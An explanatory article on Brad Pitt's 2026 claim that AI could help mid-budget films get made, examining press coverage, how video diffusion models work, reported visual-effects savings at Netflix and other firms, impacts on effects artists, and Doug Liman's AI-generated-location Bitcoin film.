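# Brad Pitt's claim that AI could help mid-budget films get made

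## What Brad Pitt said about AI in August 2026

In an interview that *Esquire* published on 10 August 2026, the American actor and film producer Brad Pitt said that artificial intelligence, "if used as a tool", would help films with budgets of $40 million to $90 million get made. The writer Ryan D'Agostino spoke to him at his home in Los Angeles, as Krinsky reported in *Brad Pitt Says He Is No Longer Sober* (2026). They discussed Pitt's drinking, his family and his films, and AI took up a small part of the conversation. By the next day, newspapers and websites from Athens to Mumbai had singled out his remarks on AI because they touched on two of Hollywood's current worries, the arrival of AI in film production and the decline of the mid-budget film.

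By Pitt's figures, a mid-budget film costs $40 million to $90 million to produce, excluding marketing. The term has no official limits. GeekTyrant's *Brad Pitt Says AI Could Help Save Mid-Budget Movies* places in that range many of the adult dramas, thrillers and action films that studios made before the cinema business shifted towards huge franchise productions and fairly cheap projects. The A.V. Club's *Brad Pitt is embracing AI for the sake of mid-budget movies* groups small and mid-budget films together. The People's Movies' *Brad Pitt Backs AI Filmmaking "As A Tool"* quotes an X user who thought it "hilarious" that $90 million could count as mid-budget and reckoned that the same money would pay for ten good films.

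The AI here is mostly generative AI, software that learns patterns from many examples and then produces new images, video, speech or music. Pitt was talking about its use in visual effects, which are images that artists make or change by computer and combine with filmed footage. A visual effect may be a burning aircraft or an ordinary street with its modern signs painted out.

### The remarks

Pitt's main claim appears in almost identical form in Cooper-Fiske's *Brad Pitt says AI will allow mid-budget films to get made*, for the Press Association, and Ortiz's *Brad Pitt Sees AI as a 'Tool'* (2026), for TheWrap. Pitt first acknowledged "a lot of pushback against AI". He then called AI "the very thing" that would help mid-budget films, provided people use it as a tool.

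Pitt's sentence does not mention visual effects. Reporters made that link when they described the context. Reality Tea's *Brad Pitt Defends AI as Debate Over Its Role in Movies Intensifies* (2026) reports that he made the remark while discussing how AI could be used for visual effects, and the agency story in Deccan Chronicle, *Brad Pitt Says AI Could Help Get More Mid-Budget Films Made*, also explains the claim as being about making expensive effects affordable. There is no good reason to doubt these accounts, but the passages they quote contain no estimate of the saving and no example of a film that got made because of AI. The A.V. Club complained at the time that Pitt had not gone into specifics.

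Pitt was more guarded about acting. According to Cooper-Fiske, the subject came up after Pitt heard that AI had produced a video of him fighting Tom Cruise. The filmmaker Ruairi Robinson had made the video in February from a two-sentence prompt, mxdwn reported. Asked whether the technology could eventually replace actors, Pitt said it depended on "who's creating it". He imagined a storyteller who knows what emotion the scene needs, searches through what the software offers and keeps pushing it in the direction they want. "So they could, but the final product might not be my choices", he said, adding that it also wouldn't contain what he had discovered in the part.

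The reports differ on what Pitt was asked. Reality Tea reports the question as whether an AI Brad Pitt could have served for *Heart of the Beast*, the film he was about to release. Deccan Chronicle reports it as whether AI could replicate one of his performances, and The People's Movies connects it with Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" from the production studio Particle6. Pitt's reply, "So they could", concedes a great deal if the question was about replacing actors as a profession, but much less if it was about imitating him in one role. Reality Tea also includes a false start that the other reports leave out, "Well, they would have got it—no, because", which suggests he was thinking about a particular film. The narrower reading is probably right, although the interviewer may well have raised the Cruise video before asking about the film.

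On either reading, Pitt's reservation was about authorship. A director with good software might get a convincing Brad Pitt on screen, but the choices would be the director's. Pitt did not say that an artificial performance would look worse or that audiences would reject it.

Pitt then discussed body scans, which are detailed digital records of an actor's shape and surface, and sometimes of how the actor moves. Effects artists can use a scan to build a digital double, a computer model of the actor that they can place in a shot, for instance when a stunt would be too dangerous. Deccan Chronicle lists battle sequences and de-ageing (making an actor look younger digitally) among other uses. Pitt said that productions had been scanning him for 20 years and that he had always written into his contracts that he owned the scans. He then had them destroyed, "because I'm paranoid Ozark boy", a reference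 to the hill country of Missouri where he grew up.

Pitt now regrets that the scans were destroyed, saying, "I should have kept them!" Deccan Chronicle's fuller text probably shows why. Just before this, he said that "they" were telling all actors to scan themselves, though he did not say who "they" were. His change of mind is understandable. Destroying a scan was the safe choice when it was mainly something other people might misuse, but it means losing an asset once an actor can license a digital copy of himself or use it to control what others make of him.

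Most accounts end with Pitt's remarks on music. He had recently heard an AI song that he called "pretty damn good", though he noticed "a repetitive nature to it" and thought it would not be the same as hearing "a woman's voice, a person's voice". He did not name the song in the remarks the agencies quoted. Reality Tea puts this passage directly after his prediction that AI would be "a very interesting experiment", so he seems to have meant the song as an example of the experiment going better than he expected, but with something missing.

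It is unclear what Pitt was referring to in his firmest denial of what AI can do. Reality Tea quotes him as saying that "AI cannot do that" and interprets "that" as the depiction of emotion. The A.V. Club doesn't include the quote, but reports that he thought AI could never recreate a concert he had seen in Paris, where Thom Yorke of Radiohead joined the jazz band of Flea, the Red Hot Chili Peppers' bassist, for some Marvin Gaye songs. Both may be describing the same remark. If so, Pitt was talking about a live concert, and it would be a stretch to treat the quote as his verdict on AI and screen acting.

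### How the headlines read him

Many outlets presented Pitt as a plain advocate of AI. The A.V. Club described him as "embracing AI", and Reality Tea described him as defending it. By late September, The News International's *Brad Pitt lands in trouble after endorsing AI* (2026) reported that he was in trouble for "endorsing" it. The People's Movies went furthest, paraphrasing him as arguing that AI-generated content was simply the future of filmmaking at certain budgets. None of his quoted words support that claim. He spoke of a tool that helps people make films, not of films that consist of generated content.

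There is also some reason to doubt the "trouble". The News International took it from RadarOnline, a celebrity gossip site, whose unnamed insiders said that studio executives wanted Pitt to promote cinemas and that people across Hollywood feared for their jobs. The fear about jobs is real, but anonymous gossip is very weak evidence of what studio executives thought of Pitt.

The headline of Orfanidou's *Μπραντ Πιτ για AI* (2026), in HuffPost Greece, leaned the other way. It led with Pitt's answer about acting, that AI could "copy" his performance but not the way he would play the role. This is close to what he said but firmer, because his "might not" became "not", and the headline omitted the mid-budget claim. Euronews' *'A very interesting experiment'* (2026) described his position better by stating that he "backs certain use of AI". GeekTyrant likewise concluded that he was neither simply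 for nor against AI.

Even the careful reports differ on how sure Pitt was. The Press Association described AI in its headline as *allowing* mid-budget films to get made, which suggests that nothing else stands in their way, while Deccan Chronicle wrote only that it *could* help. Pitt himself predicted that AI would "help". His wording leaves room for other obstacles, but what happens in the film business can still show whether he was right.

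### Why his view carries weight, and where his interests lie

Pitt's opinion about film budgets is worth more than most actors' because he also produces films. He co-founded the production company Plan B in 2001, and MovieWeb lists *The Departed*, *The Tree of Life* and *If Beale Street Could Talk* among its credits. According to Apple's *Brad Pitt* profile, he has won Academy Awards for Best Supporting Actor and Best Picture, the latter of which goes to a film's producers. Even The A.V. Club, which mocked his remarks, conceded that Plan B makes the kind of film he was talking about and that he knows how to get a $90 million production under way. A producer hears why financiers turn projects down, but he does not necessarily know what an effects shot costs or how much of that cost software can remove. Those points need figures, which his word can't replace.

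Pitt was promoting *Heart of the Beast*, which he produced and starred in, as Bernabe noted in *Brad Pitt opens up about sobriety, suicidal thoughts and more* (2026). The film, David Ayer's survival thriller about a special forces officer stranded in Alaska with his combat dog, was due in cinemas on 25 September. A producer gains directly when effects get cheaper, but the same saving may mean that effects artists lose their jobs to the software, which Pitt did not address in his quoted remarks.

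He also had a second film on the way, *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, which the August reports called *The Adventures of Cliff Booth*. In it he returns to the stuntman he played in Quentin Tarantino's *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*. Tarantino wrote the script, and Pitt took it to the director David Fincher. By late November the film had met the "pushback" Pitt mentioned in August, and Fincher was defending its use of AI. He argued that the technology could reduce repetitive work and keep human performers central, according to The Express Tribune's *David Fincher addresses AI backlash over Brad Pitt's new Cliff Booth film* (2026). The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn't "Hurting Cinema"* (2026) reports that he rejected the charge that it was harming cinema.

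Pitt also has unusual bargaining power as an actor. He could insist on owning his scans, and productions agreed because they wanted him. An extra or a little-known actor has far less. That advantage may partly explain why he is relatively calm about digital copies.

### Two claims in one

Pitt's remark about mid-budget films combines two predictions. The first is that AI makes visual effects cheaper. The second is that cheaper effects lead studios and financiers to pay for the production of films they would otherwise have refused.

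Righini Carrington, who runs the AI film company James Drake Media, answered Pitt in the trade magazine *Broadcast*. He took Pitt to mean that AI could cut costs on effects-heavy productions that studios have largely stopped greenlighting, and he agreed. His evidence is only about cost. His company made *Freedom*, a 20-minute short that puts real actors in AI-generated surroundings, for around £30,000, and he estimates that a traditional production could easily have cost £500,000 or more. The second figure is his own guess about a film that nobody made, and he sells the method that the comparison favours. A short film also tells us little about the cost of a feature that has to pay well-known actors and a full crew. Lake (2025), in the *Fortune* article *TV and movies are so expensive to produce*, expected AI to bring some efficiencies but no large cut in production costs. The article appeared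 in June 2025, before the video model behind the Cruise clip existed.

Even if the savings are real, they may not be enough to get a film made. Consider a hypothetical film with a budget of $60 million, including $12 million for visual effects. If AI halves the effects bill, the film costs $54 million, a tenth less. Pitt would then be right about cost, but a studio that rejected the film at $60 million would still have to accept it at $54 million. That decision would also depend on how much the studio expected the film to earn.

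Producers may spend the saving on the film instead of asking the studio for less money. Righini Carrington thinks the interesting part is that the same budget "can put considerably more on screen", with the money going to better actors, writers and directors. The film would then be more attractive but would still cost $60 million. That may persuade a financier who doubted that it would sell, but not one who thought $60 million was too much to risk.

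## How AI changes the cost of visual effects

That example assumed a halved effects bill. How much AI can actually save depends on where the money goes, and most of it goes on people's time. Vitrina's *VFX Budget Breakdown in 2026*, a guide on a commercial site for finding effects suppliers, puts wages and fees at roughly 60–70% of a typical effects budget. The rest goes on computers, software licences and the systems that move work between artists.

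### A shot and its stages

A thriller might need an eight-second shot in which a handheld camera follows a woman running down a city street while a tower block collapses behind her. The crew films the woman and the street, and the production hires a visual effects company to add the collapse.

Work usually starts with camera tracking, also called matchmoving. An artist uses software to follow fixed points in the footage, such as window corners, and work out where the camera was in every frame. Without this, the computer-made tower would slide against the real street. Barber, writing about data from many effects shots, lists the things that make tracking hard: odd lenses, motion blur, objects that block the view, poor lighting and featureless landscapes.

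Artists then cut the woman out of the background, a process called rotoscoping, so that the dust and rubble can pass behind her. The shot has 192 frames at cinema's usual 24 frames a second, and her outline changes in all of them. Loose hair and blurred arms take the longest. Other artists clean up the footage, painting out a crew member's reflection or a parked production van.

Meanwhile, modellers build the tower in the computer and give its surfaces the look of concrete and glass. Animators decide how it falls, and simulation software calculates how the pieces break and the dust spreads. A lighting artist matches the tower's lighting to the sun in the street. A bank of computers then renders the tower, calculating the final picture of it frame by frame. Finally, a compositing artist combines the street, tower, dust and woman into one image and matches their colour, focus and grain.

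The director and the effects supervisor review each version and ask for changes. If the director wants a slower collapse, artists have to redo the simulation, then the lighting, rendering and compositing.

Effects houses price this work largely by the hour. According to Cartoon Brew, they go through a film shot by shot and add up the artist hours for each task. Effects Corner (2007), a blog about the trade, gives the example of a supervisor who allows five days for an artist to light a scene and work out its look. Estimates also have to leave room for changes. The hours vary widely between shots. FXiation Digitals, an effects company, estimates a couple of hours to remove a wire from a static shot and dozens of hours for a leading computer-generated character in a moving one. Barber also found that the time for tracking, cutting out and clean-up varied greatly from show to show, so no single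 split of the hours applies to every film.

Some AI tools shorten one stage without changing the order of work. For example, software can draw a first outline of the running woman, and an artist then repairs the edges. The saving can't exceed what that stage cost. A video model can skip several stages by producing the tower, its fall, the dust and the light on them together, with no detailed 3D model, simulation or render. The largest claimed savings come from skipping stages this way.

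### How a video model turns noise into footage

A video model is an AI system that generates or alters moving images. Most current ones use diffusion, a method in which software starts with random numbers, or "noise", and gradually turns them into a picture. On a screen, the noise would look like television static.

The developer first trains the system on a very large collection of clips with written descriptions. An encoder, a neural network that compresses images, turns each clip into a much smaller grid of numbers covering its height, width and duration. The training software then mixes noise into that grid:

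x_t = a_t · x_0 + b_t · ε

Here x_0 is the compressed clip, ε is the noise, and a_t and b_t set the proportions. As t increases, the result goes from nearly all clip to nearly all noise. A second network estimates ε from the noisy grid, t and the description. The software then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error between this estimate and ε. After many of these adjustments, the network can estimate the noise in material it did not train on.

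The software starts with pure noise to make new footage. The network estimates the noise, the software removes a little of it, and they repeat this, often for several dozen steps. The early steps determine where things are and how they move, and the later ones add texture and fine detail. A decoder then expands the small grid into full-sized frames. The network processes all the frames of a clip together, which is why a tower can look the same at the end as at the start.

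Text steers every step. Another network turns the user's prompt into numbers that go in alongside the noisy grid. Many systems make one estimate with the prompt, ε_c, and one without it, ε_0, and then exaggerate the difference:

ε̂ = ε_0 + w(ε_c − ε_0)

A higher w makes the footage follow the prompt more closely, usually with less variety and sometimes with a less natural look.

Shots are hard to specify in words, however, so effects artists mostly rely on pictures. A still image can serve as the first frame or fix the look of the building. When artists start with existing footage, the software adds only part of the noise and then generates the new version from the result. Adding less noise preserves more of the filmed street's layout and movement but leaves less room for change. The cut-out of the running woman can serve as a mask that keeps her exactly as the camera recorded her. Artists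 can also guide the collapse with a crude animation of falling grey blocks, or keep the street in place with a depth map, a greyscale image that records how far each object is from the camera.

Eyeline, Netflix's effects and research studio, works largely in this way. Its vice-president Mohsen Mousavi described the approach at the View Conference in Turin in October 2026, and *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, Фильм Про's Russian summary of a *Variety* report, gives the main points. Eyeline's artists use AI to change the location, crowd, lighting or even camera position after the actor has performed the scene, rather than generating shots from a text prompt alone.

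### Why artists still have to finish the shot

Mousavi said generative models can do 60–70% of the job. The real work of effects artists, he said, begins after that: keeping frames stable so that faces don't drift, reaching the necessary resolution, and giving the filmmakers full control. Costs wouldn't necessarily fall by 60–70%, because his figure describes how close the picture gets to being finished, and the last part of a shot can take longer than everything before it.

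Control is difficult partly because the process begins with random numbers, so a fresh run gives a different tower. Artists can reuse the same numbers, but changing the prompt may still alter things the director wanted to keep. Mousavi gave water as an example. The models' results are unpredictable, and an effects artist often has to "break" the physics of a liquid to get the right dramatic effect. Eyeline is trying to let artists set the thickness, speed and foam of generated water at chosen moments, as they already can with conventional simulation.

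Consistency gets harder once the film cuts to another angle. A tower made with conventional effects is a three-dimensional model, so its windows are in the same places in every shot. A video model has no such object and must generate matching windows again from the prompt and reference pictures. The consultancy Roland Berger highlights this gap between striking individual results and the consistency a production needs in *AI in VFX where automation is changing the pipeline*. It does not think the new tools have replaced the established workflow yet.

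Resolution matters more in a cinema than on a phone. A 4K cinema frame has about 8.8 million pixels, more than four times as many as ordinary high definition. Software can enlarge a smaller image, but it has to generate the missing detail, which may flicker from frame to frame.

All these problems lead to repeated attempts. Each attempt uses computing time, but paying people to review the results and choose among them often costs more. Sohonet, which sells tools for reviewing footage, argues that cheaper attempts lead teams to make more of them, which adds to the reviewing. That argument suits its business, but it also fits the history of effects work. Effects Corner (2012) described the trade as labour-intensive, with very little profit, and said that changes and compressed schedules push costs up further. Vitrina cites Joseph Bell, an industry analyst who spent years at the effects house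 Industrial Light & Magic, for the view that budgets overrun mainly because the work grows after planning, rather than because individual shots are complex. Faster tools don't stop directors from asking for more work, and may well encourage them to.

### What Netflix and others say they have saved

The best-known case is *The Eternaut*, a 2025 Argentine science-fiction series. That July, Netflix co-chief executive Ted Sarandos announced that the producers had used generative AI for a sequence in which a building in Buenos Aires collapses. According to IBC, he said this was the first AI-generated final footage to appear in a Netflix original. He also said that the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional effects tools, and that it would otherwise have been too expensive for the show. Film Stories puts the series' budget at $15 million.

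Kevin Baillie, Eyeline's head of studio, later gave a second tenfold figure. In TheWrap's *Inside Netflix's Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production*, he recalled that his team had budgeted the sequence with conventional effects and found that it "would have been like 10x more". He was comparing cost, whereas Sarandos had compared time, and neither man gave a price. Baillie compared the work Eyeline did with its own estimate for conventional effects that were never made, which is a reasonable way to choose a method but weak evidence for an exact ratio.

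The production had ten days left and had already committed its whole budget. Without AI, it would probably have dropped or reduced the collapse, so Netflix gained a scene rather than saving money. VFX Voice, a trade magazine, describes the process as highly guided by artists. Eyeline used commercially available video models at the time. By October 2026, according to Фильм Про, it was relying on its own models and avoiding ready-made generators.

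Netflix's newer figures cover more work and are more modest. In July 2026 the company disclosed that productions had used generative AI on about 300 titles in the first half of the year, mostly in post-production, the work after filming. Lang (2026) reported in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* that the uses included enlarged crowds, historical battles and wide shots that establish a setting. One title was *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary with 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage". Sarandos said this footage took half the time and money that other available methods would have taken.

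Half is a better guide than nine-tenths because it is based on 17 minutes of screen time rather than one emergency. It may still overstate AI's benefit for feature films. A battle scene in a documentary doesn't have to match a famous actor's close-up in the next shot, and Sarandos did not say which other methods he had in mind. He also said that many productions would have left the shots out for lack of money or time. Mousavi made a similar point about *Brasil 70*, a drama about the 1970 World Cup, for which Eyeline created stadium crowds by combining filmed people, conventional computer graphics and generated images. He thought this would have been very hard to do with traditional methods on the show's budget.

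Sarandos took the argument further at an investor conference on 7 December 2026, when he defended the AI work in Pitt's own *Cliff Booth* film. He said that AI had made the film possible as well as cheaper (Bryant, 2026, *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher's 'Cliff Booth' Possible*). By his account, it had removed some menial technical labour and left the creative work to people. He also said that "there's a way bigger business in better movies" than in cheaper ones. Sarandos has an obvious reason to defend the film because he runs the company paying for it, but his remark supports Pitt's idea more directly than the documentary does.

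Effects houses tend to report smaller gains. In AnimationXpress' *Indian VFX industry in 2025*, the company PMG says AI has improved its production efficiency by 15–20%, particularly in building digital objects, de-ageing, replacing faces and repetitive tasks. Xavier Gens, who directed the shark thriller *Under Paris*, projected in a Reuters interview that generative AI could cut effects budgets by up to 50%, according to EM360Tech. Nikola Todorovic, co-founder of the AI effects tool Flow Studio, claims the technology can cut production costs by 95% (Dean, 2026, *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie*).

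Claimed savings generally shrink as the amount of work behind them grows. A seller claims 95%, while the reported savings are about 90% for one urgent sequence, 50% for 17 minutes of a documentary, and 15–20% for a company's general workflow. These figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. But a producer planning several hundred varied shots has more in common with PMG than with the people who rescued one sequence in ten days.

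### What *Freedom* can tell a producer

Righini Carrington claims that *Freedom* cost £30,000, against an estimated £500,000 for a traditional version. That saving of roughly 94% is near the top of that range. His article does not mention asking an effects house to bid for the traditional version. Probably no one would have paid £500,000 for an experimental short, so the likely alternative, as with *The Eternaut*, was a smaller film or none.

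The comparison also covers more than effects. Righini Carrington lists sets, location shoots, crews, extras, travel and equipment among the things AI can reduce. He says the costs "move", mainly to human talent and AI generation. However, he does not break down the £30,000, so a reader cannot tell whether everyone involved received a normal wage. This matters because low or deferred pay is common on short films, with or without AI.

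*Freedom* cost about £1,500 a minute. That is decent evidence that a small team can put real actors in elaborate generated settings for very little money, though it is no guide to the price of a feature. The film won three awards in Warsaw. Righini Carrington insists that the saving holds only when experienced filmmakers direct the technology. His firm's close ties to the AI Movie Awards, a London event for films of this kind, give him no motive to invent that condition.

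### Netflix's purchase of Ben Affleck's company

Netflix has spent heavily on a different sort of tool. In March 2026 it bought InterPositive, a small company that the actor and director Ben Affleck founded four years earlier. Affleck says in Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers* that he found early video models inadequate for film work. His team shot its own training footage on a soundstage, under conditions like those of a full production, and built a deliberately small model around filmmaking techniques rather than actors' performances.

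A production can then adapt the model to its own film or series by feeding in its dailies, the raw footage from each day's shooting. TheWrap calls the result a "mini-model". Filmmakers can use it to add a missing shot, correct the lighting or improve a background. Bloomberg Government's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) also lists colour adjustment and reframing (changing how a shot is cropped or composed). Netflix stresses that the tool does not generate whole scenes or actors from a written prompt.

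Training the system on the film's own footage should help with consistency, since it gives the system examples of that film's sets, lenses and light. The system could also save money outside the effects budget. If an editor finds that a scene lacks a shot, the production usually brings back actors and crew to film it. A convincing substitute made from existing footage would avoid that expense.

The price Netflix paid for InterPositive shows how much it expects from the firm. mxdwn Movies' *Netflix Pays $587 Million To Purchase Ben Affleck's AI Firm InterPositive* (2026) gives the sum in its title. Netflix's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the American financial regulator, lists a similar figure, $585.7 million, for cash spent on acquisitions in the first three months of the year. The price is high for a company with a team of 16, but it is only about 3% of the $20 billion that Netflix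 might spend on content in 2026.

It does not show that the savings have arrived. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, told TheWrap in March that InterPositive was not yet complete and ready for every production. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reported that in July Sarandos still called the results "early days". Independent producers may have to wait much longer. According to The Next Web (2026), Netflix will offer the technology to its creative partners and has no plans to sell it. As things stand, a company like Pitt's Plan B could use InterPositive on a film for Netflix but not on one for a rival studio.

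### One shot in numbers

A rough calculation for the collapsing tower shows where a saving might come from and how it might disappear. The only labour-market figure it uses is the median wage for effects artists in the United States, which Vitrina's *VFX Cost Guide 2026* puts at $29 an hour, or $232 for an eight-hour day. The number of days, the price of each generated clip and the allowance for corrections are assumptions. The calculation sets wages at 65% of the conventional cost, the middle of Vitrina's range, and assumes that the other computing and software costs fall by half when a video model replaces the detailed simulation and render.

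| | Conventional | With a video model |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tracking | 1 day | 1 day |
| Cutting out and clean-up | 2 days | 1 day |
| Modelling and surfaces | 4 days | 1 day |
| Animation and simulation | 4 days | 1 day |
| Lighting and rendering | 5 days | none |
| Generating and choosing clips | none | 2 days |
| Compositing and repair | 3 days | 4 days |
| Supervision and review | 1 day | 1 day |
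| Corrections | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Total artist time** | **30 days** | **21 days** |
| Wages | $6,960 | $4,872 |
| 200 generated clips at $5 each | none | $1,000 |
| Other computing and software | $3,748 | $1,874 |
| **Total cost** | **$10,708** | **$7,746** |

The video model saves about 28%. A real bid would be higher in both columns because an effects house also has to cover employment taxes, rent and a profit margin. This shot is also expensive because it includes the whole cost of building the tower, which a film would normally spread over several shots. Spreading the cost favours the conventional method, because later shots can reuse the digital tower and are much cheaper, while a video model has to make the tower match again each time.

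The saving depends on how much correction the generated version needs. If it needs twice as many correction days and twice as many clips, its cost rises to $11,066, which eliminates the saving. If it needs no corrections, it costs about half as much as the conventional shot. A tenfold saving is not possible on these assumptions, and would require a production to skip nearly every stage and accept the model's output as it is. The rushed work on *The Eternaut* may have come close to this, although artists clearly guided it.

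A 28% saving on every effects shot would take $3.3 million off the $12 million effects bill in the earlier example. The $60 million film would then cost $56.7 million, 5.5% less.

Producers could already save that much by sending the work to India. Vitrina estimates that Indian effects studios charge 30–50% less than comparable American and British studios, and that their mid-level artists earn roughly $2.75 to $4 an hour. At the middle of that range, an artist earns $27 a day, so the nine days that the video model saves would be worth $243 in wages. That is well below the assumed $1,000 cost of generating clips, so any saving would have to come from rendering and software. AI looks cheapest when compared with effects work done in Los Angeles or London, but a careful producer may never have planned to do the work there.

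### Whether the savings have appeared

The A.V. Club replied to Pitt that AI's power to save money "has yet to bear out in reality". It cited executives at the chip company Nvidia who had found human work cheaper than heavy use of AI, and Doug Liman's Bitcoin film, which still cost $70 million. It also asked what a producer saves by having a computer redo something "over and over until it's perfect" when an artist could simply make it.

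This is too sceptical about individual shots. Netflix has a price for the documentary footage, and PMG has experience of its own workload. The Nvidia comparison seems to be about AI use in general, and the generated clips make up only an eighth of the cost in the tower example. The point about repetition is much stronger, because corrections wipe out the saving in that same example.

The objection is strongest for whole films. *The Eternaut*, *Brasil 70* and the documentary all suggest that AI let a production add or keep something, but none shows that a total budget fell. This may continue. Gerut reports that Sarandos expects Netflix to put its savings into more content, and a director who can now afford a stadium crowd will probably ask for one. If so, effects would get cheaper but film budgets would hardly fall.

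Skilled filmmakers could also produce extensive visual effects on small budgets before these tools arrived. VFX Voice reports that *All Quiet on the Western Front*, nominated for the visual effects Oscar in 2023, had about 500 effects shots on a budget of $20 million. Its director and effects supervisor knew from the start that money would be limited and planned for it.

### What happens to the artists

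Most of the effects bill is wages, so a lower bill largely means less paid work on each shot. In the tower example, artist time falls from 30 days to 21. To keep the same number of artists busy, effects houses would need about 43% more shots. Some extra demand is likely, since many productions have apparently been leaving out shots they could not afford, but there is no reason to expect it to make up for the lost work.

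Executives at the View Conference in October 2026 were cautious about replacing people. *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference* (Lang, 2026) describes a panel of seven leaders from companies including Sony Pictures Imageworks and Industrial Light & Magic. Shawn Walsh of the Cinesite Group warned against dumping an entire process for one with an unknown end. He expected the industry to need effects artists "for the foreseeable future", to manage the change to "whatever we're transitioning to". This offers artists mild comfort, but it leaves open how many of them will have a role after the transition.

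The academic article *The Limits of Disruption* (Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, 2026) argues that current discussion often overstates how far AI has replaced creative labour in effects and how far it has entered the finished images that audiences see. The article came out on 31 July, two weeks after Netflix disclosed its 300 titles, a number that makes the claim about finished images harder to sustain, at least for Netflix. The claim about labour may still be right, because a production can use AI in many shots and employ as many people as before.

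AI's effect is hard to judge from the state of the industry. VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026) recounts that effects companies had already been through a pandemic, the Hollywood strikes and the collapse of the effects group Technicolor. Any of these may explain why an artist lost a job in those years. Work has also been moving between countries. Eyeline's chief executive, Jeff Shapiro, told TheWrap in 2025 that the studio was hiring in Korea and India, growth that might feel like decline in Los Angeles.

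The risk is probably greatest for beginners. Many artists learn the trade by cutting out figures, cleaning up footage and tracking cameras, repetitive jobs that software can shorten without taking over the whole shot. Laurens Ehrmann, who founded the effects studio The Yard, told the Turin audience that artists would need to develop their judgement as the tools speed up execution. Artists have usually developed that judgement by doing the work themselves for years, so effects houses will have to find another way to train them if they stop paying for this work.

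## Generated locations in Doug Liman's $70 million Bitcoin film

The American director Doug Liman, who made *The Bourne Identity* and *Edge of Tomorrow*, has used AI to generate the locations, sets and lighting for a whole feature, which make up a much larger part of a film's budget than effects shots. The film stars Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot, Pete Davidson and Isla Fisher. It reportedly cost $70 million, which is within Pitt's range, so it is probably the closest test of his claim so far.

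The producers announced the film in August 2025 as *Killing Satoshi*. It was called *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* in April 2026, when TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie* described two visits to the set, and is now titled *Bitcoin*. Gadot plays a journalist who investigates Craig Wright (Affleck), an Australian computer scientist who says he invented Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Davidson plays Calvin Ayre, the gambling and cryptocurrency businessman who recruits her.

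### From drawings to a grey box

The production designer, Oliver Scholl, began work on the sets in October 2025 with hand drawings, 3D models and rendered pictures. His team fed these images into the AI software, which generated versions of the sets before filming started. The cinematographer, Henry Braham, used the same program to light each scene. Scholl told TheWrap that it was "the same process" as on a traditional film. He contrasted it with typing a request into ChatGPT and accepting the result, because his software started from his team's own pictures.

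The producers converted a former car showroom in West London into a studio with a stage they called the "gray box". Gray screen covered the whole room, and large overhead lamps lit it evenly. The walls had big Xs on them, which No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* describes as tracking marks. The construction team built simple stand-ins for things like stairs and platforms. The costumes, the props and the prosthetic make-up on Affleck's face were real.

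Film crews more often put actors in front of a green or blue screen than a grey one, because software can then remove everything of that colour. The producers tested both colours and got worse results than with grey, perhaps because a coloured screen tints skin and hair. The even lighting leaves few shadows that could conflict with the sun or street lamp added later, but artists must then work out how the new light falls on every moving face.

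Filming took 20 days and finished in March 2026. Liman then began 30 weeks of post-production with 55 AI artists. Ryan Kavanaugh, one of the producers, said the AI takes the recorded performance and builds everything else around it. He would not name the program, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work a video model does and how much is ordinary compositing.

The A.V. Club's *Reports from Doug Liman's Big Gray AI Movie Box sound bleak* compares the method to StageCraft, the Industrial Light & Magic system that surrounds actors with a giant screen. With StageCraft, artists have to prepare the backgrounds before the shoot, but the actors can see them and the screen lights their faces. In Liman's grey box, the actors had to imagine the locations, but he can keep changing them long after the shoot.

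*Bitcoin* was filmed with real people in real clothes, so the producers' description of it as the first "fully-generated, studio-quality AI feature film" is misleading. Kavanaugh insisted that "the performances are the performances", but according to Engadget's *Bitcoin biopic starring Casey Affleck to use AI to generate locations*, a British casting notice reserved the producers' right to "change, add to, take from" and otherwise reprocess what actors did. The A.V. Club's *Sounds like Doug Liman and Pete Davidson's Bitcoin biopic is being filmed* repeats an explanation from *Variety* that if an actor's delivery and movement didn't quite match, the team could improve them with AI instead of reshooting the scene. Ruimy (2026), in *Doug Liman’s ‘Bitcoin’ Will Have AI-Enhanced Versions of Zuckerberg, Putin*, adds that AI will make some actors' faces look more like the public figures they play.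 The leading actors may well have stricter terms. Gadot says that her contract kept AI away from her performance.

### The $300 million version

Kavanaugh told TheWrap that his team had worked out that the film would cost over $300 million to make "practically", meaning with real locations. On his figures, AI removed 77% of the cost. Other outlets reported the number differently. The A.V. Club gives $230 million as the amount saved, which is $300 million minus the $70 million budget. Ruimy puts the conventional cost at $200–300 million, and Film Stories' *Gal Gadot defends starring in AI film* puts the saving at about $200 million.

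Kavanaugh has a strong interest in a high estimate of what the film would have cost to make conventionally. He and his partners founded Acme AI & FX, which produced the film, plans ten more projects and is building a third studio in New York. The estimate is their own, with no public breakdown or competing bid to support it. No Film School thinks nobody could check it without reading the script or asking a line producer, who draws up a film's detailed budget, to go through it. It also doubts that a thriller about a journalist could cost as much as an *Avatar* sequel, and asks whether the film is really a $70 million advertisement for Acme.

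That suspicion is reasonable, but Kavanaugh may not have invented the number. The script has about 200 separate locations, "from Antarctica to Antigua to Vegas", so the claimed saving averages about $1.15 million per location. Flying a large crew to Antarctica could easily cost that much, though filming in a bar or an office shouldn't. The claim is weaker in assuming that someone would have filmed the script conventionally at all, since Kavanaugh himself called that version "obviously unproducible".

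Without AI, a producer would have changed the plan long before spending $300 million. The writer could have cut or merged locations, one city could have stood in for three, and a snowy field in Norway would have passed for Antarctica. Effects artists could have created the remaining locations with conventional backgrounds or a StageCraft screen.

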